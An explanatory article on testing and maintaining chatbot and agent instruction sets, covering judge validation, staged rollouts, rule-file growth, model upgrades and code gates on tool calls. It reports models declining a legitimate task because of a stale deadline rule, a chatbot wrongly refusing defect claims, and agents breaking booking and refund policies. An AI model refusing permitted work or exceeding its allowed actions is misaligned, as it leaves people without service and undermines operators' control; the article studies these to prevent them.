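### Checking and correcting the judge

A team can require a judge model to pass a test before relying on it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) needed a judge to detect lies by agents. Two people labelled 60 dialogues without seeing any judge's answers, and the researchers used 30 to develop the grading prompt and the other 30 for a final check. On both halves, a judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15 per cent of the lies it flagged. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude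 Haiku 4.5 met both requirements.

The manager could do the same, but 60 randomly chosen replies would contain only one or two errors. She should add known failures to the sample, such as the 31 wrong refusals the blunt rule caused.

Once she knows how often the judge errs, she can correct its totals. Let $m$ be the share of real errors that it misses, $f$ the share of good replies that it wrongly fails, and $r$ the share of all replies that it fails. The estimated true error rate is

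$$p = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

If a judge with the error rates from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* failed 10 per cent of replies, the estimated true failure rate would be $(0.10-0.018)/(1-0.399-0.018)$, or about 14 per cent. This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of agents that handle transactions, argues that researchers should use a judge's miss rate to correct the quality they report, rather than just reporting the miss rate alongside it.

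The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the same judge failed 3 of 200 replies, or 1.5 per cent, the estimated error rate would be below zero, because the judge's usual rate of false alarms is higher than 1.5 per cent. For the refund rule, it makes more sense for a person to read every reply the judge fails and a random sample of those it passes. If the person reads one in 50 of the passed replies and finds 2 errors, the judge has probably missed about 100, though an estimate based on so few errors is rough.

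When the manager compares old instructions with new ones, the judge may also miss more failures in one version than in the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that judges accepted the failures of stronger agents more often than those of weaker ones, presumably because a capable agent's mistakes look more convincing. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7 and 17.9 per cent of failed attempts, depending on the agent. If the old and new instructions each caused 100 failures and the judge's miss rate rose from 4.7 to 17.9 per cent, it would report a drop from 95 failures to 82 with no real improvement. Two versions of one support chatbot probably differ much less than the agents in that study. Still, the 31 wrong refusals may be easier to spot than the mistakes that remain under the rewritten rule, so the manager should check the judge on some replies from each version. *Transport-Safe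 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically but does not test its procedure on live judges.

### Reviewers whose standards change

All these studies use human judgments as the standard, but people change their minds about what counts as an error. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

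Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two people at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs if most of the entries were proper nouns. One participant admitted giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Another thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

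The models in that study are long out of date, but the difficulty comes from the human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer of refund conversations reads, "The return period has ended, but our team may be able to help with a refund." She might pass this reply at first, then start failing replies like it after seeing ten customers take it as a promise. If she graded the old instructions on Monday and the new rule on Tuesday, the new rule will look worse only because she became stricter. She can avoid this by reading a few dozen replies before settling the criteria, mixing replies from both versions, hiding which version produced each one, and rechecking her earlier grades whenever a criterion changes.

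Reviewers agree more easily on narrow questions. The two people who checked the judge in *PROBE* disagreed on only one of 208 cases, although they had the advantage of having written the paper. Reviewers for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found it hard to assess compliance with a whole policy. "Did the reply promise a refund?" is therefore a better question for a reviewer than "Did the chatbot follow our policy?"

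### Releasing the rule to a few customers

Test cases come from past conversations, so they miss questions that customers haven't asked yet. The manager therefore first gives the rewritten rule to 5 per cent of customers, chosen at random, and leaves the others on the old instructions. Each customer should stay with one version for the whole conversation. Comparing the two groups over the same days is better than comparing this month with last month, because last month may have had a sale or a bad batch of sofas.

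At 5 per cent, the trial would cover about 250 defect conversations in a month. The blunt rule would wrongly refuse about 39 of them, against 4 under the old instructions, and anyone reading those conversations would notice. A one-day trial would be far less informative because it would cover only about eight defect conversations, and the blunt rule would have a 26 per cent chance of getting them all right.

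The manager should read the defect conversations or have someone else do it, because satisfaction scores are too crude to show the change. She should also decide in advance when to withdraw the rule and restore the old instructions, for example if the chatbot wrongly refuses more than 10 of the first 250 defect claims. A rule with a true error rate of 2 per cent would exceed that limit only a little more than 1 per cent of the time.

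Setting the limit beforehand also protects her from a common mistake. An ordinary 95 per cent range is valid only for a single look at the data, so someone who checks it every morning and acts on the first alarming result will eventually withdraw a good rule. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a somewhat wider range that remains valid however often she checks the data.

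The manager needs to be able to undo a new rule quickly, so before changing anything she should save a dated copy of the complete old instructions outside the platform, since not every platform keeps earlier versions. Restoring them doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong answer, so she also needs a list of the conversations that took place under the new rule. Once the rule is live for everybody, she should keep reading a small random sample of conversations each week, and keep the test sets for when the vendor changes the model.

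### Removing rules one at a time

The manager can use the same test sets to measure the effect of rules that have been in the prompt for years. In an ablation like Anthropic's, the manager removes one rule, runs all the cases, notes which results changed, and puts the rule back before removing the next.

Testing 40 rules on 600 cases by removing one rule at a time takes 24,600 conversations, including a run of all 600 cases with no rule removed. If a conversation averages five replies, the model reads 5,000 tokens for each reply, and a million tokens cost $2, the test costs about $1,200, excluding grading. A smaller retailer might test only the rules about refunds.

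At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 40 comparisons will make about two rules appear to matter through luck alone. The manager should repeat any surprising result on fresh cases. A rule that appears to do nothing may still be useful. Two rules may duplicate each other, so that removing either one has no effect but removing both does. A rule against giving medical advice may matter in only one conversation out of 10,000, and a set of 600 will almost certainly not include such a conversation.

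### Whether teams test their prompts

Most of the evidence on practice concerns programmers, and it suggests that they test prompts much less than the code around them. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 439 open-source agent applications and 39 of the toolkits developers use to build them. Only about 1 per cent of the sampled test functions dealt with prompts. More than 70 per cent of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, which behave predictably and are easier to test.

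*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that 87.3 per cent of 157 open-source agent projects had conventional software tests, and 49.7 per cent had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test. A single such test was enough for a project to count towards the second figure, even if it did not run when somebody edited a prompt. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) found that 59.7 per cent of the code updates that changed a prompt added features and only 18.9 per cent fixed bugs, so a team that tests prompts only after a bug fix will miss most of the changes.

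Companies may test in ways that public code doesn't show. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had working agents. Fifteen had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on trials with live users, feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Every team that used a model to judge answers also had people check its judgments, for example by sending the answers it was unsure of to an expert and checking a random sample of the rest.

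The support-team lead at AutoDS who used to release a change and watch what happened was probably not alone. The tools have improved since then, but there is still no settled method for testing a change. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda that came out of a workshop, lists regression testing of prompts as future work. One of its open questions is what should count as a regression when the same instructions can produce a different answer each time. The manager has to decide that for her own chatbot. She could reasonably ignore a reworded greeting but treat every newly refused defect claim as a regression until she has read it.

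## Maintaining a growing set of rules

The refund rule has passed its tests and applies to every customer. Next month somebody will find another error and add another rule, and hardly anyone will remove one. In a few years the manager may have 60 rules, some of them written by people who have left the company, for a model the vendor has since replaced.

### How rule files grow

The best evidence on this comes from programmers, who keep instructions for their coding agents in text files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. They store these files in repositories, which keep every past version, so researchers can see when each instruction was added or removed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226 per cent over the file's life. Much of this increase came from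 a minority of files that grew enormously. The median file grew by only about 19 per cent, and in about a quarter of the projects the number of instructions fell.

People seldom removed instructions one at a time. Wholesale rewrites, in which a single change deleted at least three quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2 per cent of removals. In 52 files with a long enough history, the first rewrite cut the median number of instructions by 73.1 per cent. The files then grew by 4.8 per cent with each change, up from 2.8 per cent before the rewrite.

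The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually. Chakrabarti fitted the chance of deletion with the formula

$$h(a) = s\,e^{-ba}$$

where $a$ is the number of changes to the file since the instruction appeared, $s$ is 0.072 and $b$ is 0.222. The chance is 5.8 per cent at the first change and 0.8 per cent at the tenth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each change gives an estimate that 74.5 per cent of instructions would stay until a rewrite, if one ever came.

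A list of rules stops growing only when removals catch up with additions. Suppose the retailer adds two rules a month and each rule has a 5 per cent chance of being removed each month. The list levels off at 40 rules, when removals also average two a month. If three quarters of the rules are never removed, the list keeps growing. Those permanent rules alone would pass 40, Zendesk's limit, in a little over two years and reach 90 in five.

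### Why people keep old rules

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to people forgetting what the rules were for. Adding a rule takes a minute and deals with an error that somebody has just seen, but removing one safely is easy only for someone who knows why it is there. A manager who remembers that "Do not quote prices from the spring catalogue" dates from a misprint can delete it once the catalogue is out of use. Otherwise, she has to show that the chatbot does just as well without it. Removing one rule at a time can mislead her, because if two rules are duplicates, each will seem unnecessary even though one of them may be needed. To be certain, she would have to test every combination of rules, and 40 rules have more than a trillion combinations ($2^{40}$).

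In practice, she can test the rules one at a time without a complete proof. She removes a rule, runs her tests, and puts it back only if the results get worse, then moves to the next rule with the earlier deletions still in place. If two rules duplicate each other and the tests show she needs one, the chatbot will fail when she removes the second, so she keeps that one. This takes 40 rounds of testing and may not produce the shortest possible list. The harder problem is that her tests may not cover the situation that prompted a forgotten rule.

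Some of Chakrabarti's other results fit the explanation. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Only 0.9 per cent of instructions included a reason, but files that had ever contained a reason were 33 per cent less likely to be rewritten. Older instructions were less likely to be deleted, but they should have been more likely to be if people mostly deleted instructions because they were out of date.

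Another possible explanation is that people delete bad instructions early, so the remaining old ones are mostly good. In Chakrabarti's main analysis, this fitted the data far worse than forgetting did. In a second analysis the gap was much smaller, with a fit of 0.54 against 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both may be happening.

### An experiment with notes

Chakrabarti then tested whether notes could stop the list of rules from growing. Each trial used a writing task with two or three hidden requirements, such as an exact number of sentences. One model wrote a response using the current rules. A program checked the response and, if it failed, returned a vague error message, for example that the number of sentences was wrong. A second model, which had no memory of previous rounds, then added or deleted rules.

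In one version of the experiment, the second model could attach a note to each rule. The note recorded the failure that prompted the rule, a guess at the hidden requirement, and any guesses already ruled out. The second model could read these notes in later rounds, but the model writing the responses never saw them.

After 51 rounds, the lists without notes were 211.3 per cent longer than the original instructions, and the lists with notes were 1.4 per cent longer. The model without notes ended up with roughly six to nine rules where two or three would have been enough. Responses met 44.0 per cent of the hidden requirements with either type of list.

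That is a poor score, since the original instructions achieved 85.6 per cent. The notes kept the lists short without helping the model discover what the task required. In a 15-round version, notes from unrelated tasks produced lists as short as relevant notes did, but the share of requirements the responses met was 5.1 percentage points lower. So a model may simply delete more when it has notes, and the deletions are safe only if the notes are about the right rule.

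The setting was also far simpler than a support chatbot's. The requirements never changed, feedback came every round, and nobody replaced the model. This kind of trial and error would probably not preserve a rarely needed rule, with or without a note. Chakrabarti states that the results don't extend to system prompts.

A smaller test used instruction files from 11 real projects, with notes that a model reconstructed from each project's history. With the notes, a model cut the average file from 111 instructions to 92, and agents then satisfied 44.2 per cent of the checks, up from 42.1 per cent. Without the notes, it cut the average file only to 105 instructions, and the score fell to 37.6 per cent. The projects' own rewrites had left 27 instructions and scored 37.5 per cent. Chakrabarti ran this test only once and used models as judges, but the results suggest that notes help with realistic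 lists too.

### Faults that build up

In a survey by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), 78 per cent of developers said they changed rules to correct AI errors. Their paper, *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, also classifies 504 actual changes to rules in open-source projects, of which only 32, or 6 per cent, were corrections. The first figure counts developers and the second counts changes, so a developer who corrected one error and made twenty other changes would still count towards the 78 per cent. Project records may also omit the error that led to a rule.

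Both sources suggest that people correct errors mostly by adding text. Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a rule, 7 edited one and 3 deleted one. Only 9 of the 504 changes removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular projects for six faults. A model flagged possible faults, and a researcher checked them. The table shows the resulting number of files with each fault. The examples in the last column are invented.

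| Fault | Files out of 100 | A similar fault at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what other software already enforces | 58 | A rule to transfer certain customers, when a platform setting already does it |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Every correction since launch is still in the prompt |
| Includes instructions for rare tasks in every session | 29 | The steps for a product recall apply to all conversations |
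| Nobody has changed it since creating it | 24 | The vendor's sample rules are still there |
| Contains conflicting instructions | 16 | One rule gives 30 days for returns and another gives 60 |
| Points to a document without explaining its purpose | 14 | "See the warranty policy", with no mention of when |

The researchers took their list of faults from 14 articles and did not measure whether the faults made agents work worse. The 200-line limit comes from Anthropic's advice, but McMillan found no loss of compliance in files of 500 lines. Conflicts between instructions are more clearly a problem, because an agent can't obey both. They were concentrated in long files. Of the 16 files with conflicts, 13 had at least 200 lines. A model can help find conflicts, but somebody has to check its findings, because 12 of the 28 conflicts that the model in this study reported were false alarms.

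### Evidence from customer service

All these figures come from coding agents and may not apply to support chatbots. Support rules often state a price or a policy, so they can become false when the business changes either one. On the other hand, platforms that limit the number of rules force operators to delete some.

Studies of customer service describe maintenance work but do not count the rules a chatbot gains or loses. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) lists product launches, withdrawn help articles, edited prompts and new models among the changes that can make an assistant go wrong, and calls a "set-and-forget" assistant expensive to maintain. At Meituan, the delivery company, business staff revise procedures on their own schedule, even while a model is serving customers. Jiang and colleagues therefore rebuild their tests from the latest procedures before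 evaluating a new version of the model.

The support vendor Yellow.ai has published figures on how often a working prompt stops passing its tests. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) tested 35 of the company's agents every day for three weeks, and a new failure appeared in 7 of the 735 daily runs. The researchers attribute these failures to unannounced changes in the underlying model, but chance could also explain them. The agents had an average of 52 tests each, or about 38,000 test conversations in all, so a random failure rate of one in 5,500 would produce about 7 failures.

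Yellow.ai's software revises the prompt after each new failure. If the failure was a fluke, the revision may add an unnecessary instruction, so the manager should repeat a failed test several times before she writes a rule about it.

### When the vendor changes the model

A new model can do better overall and still get things wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures this with the negative flip rate:

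$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right})$$

If the old model handles 90 of 100 test cases correctly and the new one handles 94, the new model might have fixed 9 cases and broken 5. That is a negative flip rate of 5 in 90, or 5.6 per cent. The researchers looked for a signal that would predict which answers would flip and found none that worked across tasks, so an operator has to rerun the tests.

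The prompt affects how many errors a model upgrade introduces. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. One prompt led to far more regressions than another in nearly every model family. Going back to the old model doesn't always help, since that can break more cases than the upgrade did.

Written rules may help preserve a chatbot's behaviour when its model is upgraded. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that compliance with a requirement got worse in 22.9 per cent of cases. Drops of more than 20 per cent were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't mention the requirement. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely, on average, to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. These models are old, but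 the result is a reason not to delete every rule that the current model seems to follow unprompted. If the manager deletes one, she should keep its test cases and run them on the next model.

Moving a large set of prompts to a new model can be slow. The company Tursio needed a couple of months the first time, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). It now runs a set of tests on the new model, rewrites only the prompts that fail, repeats this until they pass, and then checks its ordinary workload. This procedure takes a couple of weeks.

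### A replay of five old failures

None of these studies tested whether a rule written for an old model is still needed on a new one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried to find out, using the AI agents that help him with job applications, language study and personal deadlines. He recorded 118 failures, nearly all in six weeks of September and October 2026. He fixed 57 by correcting the affected document, 38 with code and 23 by adding or editing a written rule.

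The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the 118 fixes and did not recur for at least a week after 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the study ended too soon. So 83 per cent of the failures with a known outcome came back, but this probably overstates how often fixes fail, because a recurrence is counted immediately while a success takes a week to confirm. Outdated documentation was the most common failure, with 48 cases, although 35 of them were found on one day of auditing. Each time a check was added for one form of it, another form appeared within nine days.

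His rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He then cut them by about a third, and they grew by another 27 per cent before the study ended.

For the replay, he chose five past failures. For each failure, he made two copies of his files, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. He then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times with each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
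|---|---|---|---|
| Left old totals in the documentation | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used an em dash in a cover letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erased unsaved notes | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

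Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can outlive the failures that prompted them. Only the reversed-decision case really tests this for a written rule, because the model checked the latest entry even without being told to. In the cover-letter test, both copies had a written ban on em dashes. In the test with unsaved notes, the model never tried the dangerous command, so the code check had nothing to block.

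Three runs are also very few. A model that still made an error half the time would avoid it in all three runs 12.5 per cent of the time. The original failures happened with other models, including Claude Opus, so an upgrade may not explain why they didn't recur.

The fifth test failed because of an unrelated rule that told agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential technical work when a deadline was close. The copied files contained deadlines from earlier in the autumn, but the agent read the real date, 19 October, from the computer, and the deadlines looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 each declined the task in all six runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash declined it in three of six, and the older Sonnet 4.5 went ahead every time. Sonnet 5.5 also declined one run of the first test.

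So the same sentence had no visible effect on one model and stopped another from working. In a support chatbot, an instruction to hand "complicated" complaints to staff might likewise do little for years, until a new model follows it strictly and transfers half the customers.

### Shorter prompts for newer models

Anthropic removed far more instructions when it cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 per cent for its newest models. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that the old prompt, with its many examples and prohibitions, had been "over-constraining Claude". Anthropic now writes a separate prompt for each model. Willison observed that the shorter prompt relies on the strongest models' judgement.

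One person at the company is responsible for the system prompt and has to approve every change to it, including cuts. Before adopting a new model, the team runs its whole set of tests to check that the model is better than the last one. The team also adds tests based on users' complaints, such as one that checks whether the model tells people to go to sleep. Even so, Cat Wu of the same team said that they are not completely confident that a change to the prompt is an improvement.

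In published advice to programmers, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, Anthropic recommends reviewing instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting rules, because Claude may choose between two conflicting rules arbitrarily. It also suggests adding an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Waiting for a second mistake would slow the growth of the list, but the retailer shouldn't wait if the first was expensive.

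### A routine for the retailer

The manager should start by writing down why each rule exists. In Chakrabarti's experiment the software removed the notes before the model read the rules, but a settings page may pass on everything in the box, so a spreadsheet is safer. Her entry for the refund rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | Chatbot promised a refund on an undamaged sofa after 45 days; the search had returned the 12-month policy without its heading |
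| Owner | Head of returns |
| Date and model | 9 September 2026, with the vendor's name for the current model |
| Tests | The original conversation, 200 late returns, 200 defect claims |
| Review when | The help article, the return period or the model changes |

A rule's owner should be whoever would know if the policy changed, even if someone else typed the rule. If the platform doesn't reveal which model it uses, the owner can at least use the date to match the rule to the vendor's update log.

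Before adding a rule, the person maintaining the prompt should look for an existing one on the same subject and edit that if possible. She can merge three rules about refunds into one, for example, but the merged rule has new wording and needs testing like any other. Merging a few rules at a time is safer than rewriting the whole prompt. Chaitanya and Gundakaram found that when a model rewrote a full prompt to fix some failures, the new prompt often failed tests that the old one had passed.

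She should retest rules whenever the vendor changes the model, and perhaps twice a year otherwise. She should start with the rules that apply to every reply, because these interfere with one another most, and the chatbot follows them less reliably as their number grows. A model can compare the rules with the current help articles, but it will miss some problems. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's files, a single check by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known outdated statements, and three checks together found 64 per cent. At least 93 per cent of what the models reported was correct, so the reported problems are worth reading, but a report of no problems is only weak evidence that the rules are current.

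She can retire a rule by switching it off in a test, then for a few customers, and then for everyone, while keeping its text and test cases in the spreadsheet. Replaying old failures is cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs cost about $3.55, so a support team could afford hundreds. *ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining agents' written procedures in companies, lets a model propose revisions but keeps the decision to deploy them separate and bases it on test results. The retailer could similarly have the rule's owner approve each removal.

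Some rules should stay even if they appear to have no effect, such as one about what to say when a customer reports that a cot has collapsed. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety instructions from automatic pruning. The case for keeping the refund rule is weaker. But even if a new model handled all 200 late returns correctly without the rule, it could still get others wrong, and keeping the rule has little downside.

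The test cases need maintenance as well. If the retailer extends its return period to 60 days, the manager has to update the rule, the help article and the expected answers in her tests together. If the tests still contain the old answers, a chatbot that correctly accepts a return on day 45 will fail, and somebody may write a rule to make it refuse such returns.

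## When to use code, retraining or human approval instead

In the manager's test, the furniture retailer's chatbot still made 3 wrong promises in 200 late returns under the rewritten rule. If the retailer connected the chatbot to a refund tool and it failed as often, it could pay out refunds by mistake, and staff would have to ask customers to return the money.

To decide whether a written rule is still enough, the manager needs to know how much harm one violation would do, whether staff can undo it, whether a program could test the condition exactly, and how often the situation arises.

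### What a violation costs

Cost and frequency together give a rough value for a code check. Suppose customers request $N$ forbidden refunds a month, and the agent would pay a share $v$ of them at a loss of $L$ each. A check that stops all of these will also wrongly block a share $f$ of the $G$ legitimate refunds, at a cost of $D$ each in staff time and goodwill. If its upkeep costs $U$ a month, the monthly saving is

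$$S = NvL - GfD - U$$

Take 100 forbidden requests, of which the agent would pay 2 per cent at $800 each. If the check also blocks 1 per cent of 300 legitimate refunds at $30 each, and upkeep costs $400, it saves $1,110 a month. An equally expensive check to stop the agent from waiving a $20 delivery fee would lose $450 a month, so a written rule is the better choice there. (All these figures are invented.)

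An average failure rate is a poor guide if a single violation can't be undone. Suppose the agent could delete the shop's order records, and a written rule against this failed in only one conversation in 100,000. With 10,000 conversations a month, the chance of at least one deletion within a year would be about 70 per cent. The manager couldn't confirm that the failure rate was so low, because by the rule of three she would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. She should instead have somebody give the agent an account without permission to delete records.

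A code check also needs a condition that a program can evaluate, such as a comparison of two dates.

| What the agent might do | Cost, and whether staff can undo it | Can a program test for it? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund on day 45 for a sofa with no defect | The price of a sofa; hard to recover | Yes, from the shop's records | Code check on the refund tool |
| Promise that refund in words | Up to the price of a sofa; staff can correct it if they find it in time | Not reliably | Written rule or scripted reply |
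| Refuse a claim for a cracked frame | A customer left with a broken sofa; staff can reverse it if they hear of it | No | Written rule, with staff deciding doubtful claims |
| Give safety advice after a cot collapses | Possibly an injury | Only partly, by keywords | Transfer to a person |
| Leave out the greeting | Almost nothing | Yes | Written rule |

### A check on the refund tool

A programmer could place a check between the agent and the payment system. It would work like this:

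1. The agent asks to refund a particular order.
2. A program looks up the delivery date, the date on which the customer first asked to return the item, and any defect that staff have confirmed.
3. If the customer first asked within 30 days of delivery, or the item proved defective within 12 months, the program lets the payment through.
4. Otherwise it blocks the payment and sends the agent an error message with the reason, which the agent can explain to the customer.

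The check works only if it uses the right data. If it counted the days up to the payment instead of the customer's first request, it would block the refund for a customer who returned a sofa on day 20 and is still waiting for the money on day 40. Staff should record whether an item is defective, because if the agent could do so, a customer might get a refund by falsely reporting a wobbling leg. This means that customers with real defects have to wait for staff to confirm them.

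The manager shouldn't assume that the payment system already enforces the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that in the airline part of the customer-service test tau²-bench, the policy document states twice that the booking system doesn't check the document's cancellation rules, so an agent that forgets one of them can cancel a booking it shouldn't.

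### How much code checks help

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) compared written rules with code checks on 300 programming tasks. The software splits a project's instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend. Language models then restate each rule in full and, for most rules, write a small program that checks it. For example, if the file forbids a command, a stand-in program intercepts and blocks it.

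With written rules alone, 67.0 per cent of the agents' finished changes had no violations, compared with 88.3 per cent with the checks. A third group of agents received comments from a critic model that had read the same instructions, and 50.3 per cent of their changes had no violations.

The comparison is biased towards the checks because the same programs gave the agents feedback and produced the scores. The checks also report some false violations. Reviewers upheld 82.8 per cent of 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code. Agents with the checks also fixed 57.3 per cent of bugs, against 53.0 per cent for those without, and this is better evidence because separate tests measured it. However, their tasks took about 29 per cent longer on average.

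Even so, 11.7 per cent of the changes broke a rule that a program was checking. All these violations were in the text of the code, where the checks only reported problems and the agent had five rounds to fix them. None involved a forbidden command, which the software could block outright. The retailer's refund check should likewise block the payment, since a warning would still let the model issue the refund.

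The closest evidence to the retailer's case comes from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. They used a model to extract rules from the written policies in tau²-bench, and a program to discard or repair rules that couldn't work. The remaining rules control a gate that allows or blocks each tool call. The gate uses tool results and the customer's messages, but not the agent's own claims.

The gate reduced the share of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. In retail the rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, which avoids the circularity in Sharma's test. But the rates without the gate depend on whether a customer's single "yes" can approve several changes. If it can, they were 36.8 per cent for the airline and 13.6 per cent for retail. The agent also ran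 on a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might have broken fewer rules without the gate.

A gate can reduce violations by stopping the agent from doing much. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it completed 47.6 per cent of its tasks, up from 39.2. Chance could explain that increase, but the agent also succeeded two, three or four times in a row more often, and those differences were statistically significant. Retail success barely changed, but 52 of the 239 successful retail attempts without the gate had broken the policy, compared with 11 of 229 with it, so much of the benefit would not show in the benchmark's score alone.

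*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar system. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the success rate from 58 to 98 per cent, but on only six selected tasks.

### False alarms, gaps and upkeep

A code check applies a badly written rule every time. Yu and colleagues' software at first turned the policy "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up a customer to authenticate them. No conversation could have got past authentication. When the researchers switched off all their tests of the extracted rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

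Even rules that work can block legitimate requests. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers on those flights upgrade their cabin, and the gate blocked the upgrades too. In a test with a workplace messaging system, success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent when a gate let the agent act only on people, channels and links the user had named. Those tasks often required the agent to use a channel or link it had found by reading.

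In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested another set of checks, which had access to the details of a tool call but not to the conversation. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

| Agent's model | Written policy only | With code checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 |

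Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused forbidden requests slightly more often with the checks. But among the 26 tasks that required it to change something, the number it completed every time fell from 13 to 5. Kang and colleagues were testing a competitor of their own system, so these results call for some caution. They also estimate that about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure, such as getting the customer's explicit agreement. A check can't enforce those requirements without reading the conversation.

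Missing rules are harder to notice than false alarms, because nobody complains about a payment that a check should have blocked. Yu and colleagues' software extracted rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two requirements the gate had no rule for, including one on where a refund may be sent. The retailer's own check has the same gap, since it covers whether to pay but not which card to pay.

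Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay of past failures included several code checks. His check on dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a dangerous command, and it missed a real one if the command contained an extra option in the middle. But it stopped all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history, so it was probably worth keeping.

Somebody also has to maintain the code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes the retail policy in tau²-bench as covering who may change an order, how many times, which reasons for cancelling are acceptable, and how customers may pay. If a business changes any of these rules, a programmer has to update the code too. If the furniture retailer extends its return period to 60 days but doesn't update the refund check, the chatbot will correctly accept a return on day 45 but fail to pay the refund.

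### Promises that no payment check can stop

Yu and colleagues state that their gate governs tool calls but not what the agent writes. The retailer's refund check has the same limit, so it can block a payment for the 45-day-old sofa while the chatbot tells the customer the money is on its way.

A filter that searches replies for the word "refund" would also catch every correct refusal. A second model could read each reply before the customer sees it, as the system Kang and colleagues built reads the conversation before allowing a tool call. That system raised the scores in the table above from 46, 72 and 48 per cent to 58, 78 and 60, although some of the individual gains could be due to chance. But a second model also makes mistakes and takes time. Yu and colleagues built a version of it, and simulated conversations took 74 per cent longer than with their gate.

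A scripted reply is more dependable where it applies. Once the software recognises a request for a refund, it can look up the order, check whether the return period has ended, and send a prewritten message with the date. The model doesn't write that message, so it can't add a promise. The model can still promise a refund if the software fails to recognise the request, or in a later reply when the customer argues.

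### Salesforce's scripted steps

Salesforce, a large supplier of business software, has moved its Agentforce product in this direction. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, reported for The Information that executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". According to the article, one of her main reasons was that models tend to ignore specific instructions.

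Salesforce disputed this account. Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, reports the company's reply that it oversimplifies how Salesforce uses the models.

In October 2025, Salesforce publicly introduced Agent Script, a language for writing fixed steps into an agent (Salesforce, 2025). In its guidance for software architects, the company explains that the previous Agentforce left every decision to the model, "with no guaranteed path through the workflow", and that identical inputs could lead to different outcomes. In *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, a post on the company's developer blog, Shrivastava (2026) writes that a prompt can tell a model to verify a customer before sharing order details but can't guarantee that the check will always come first.

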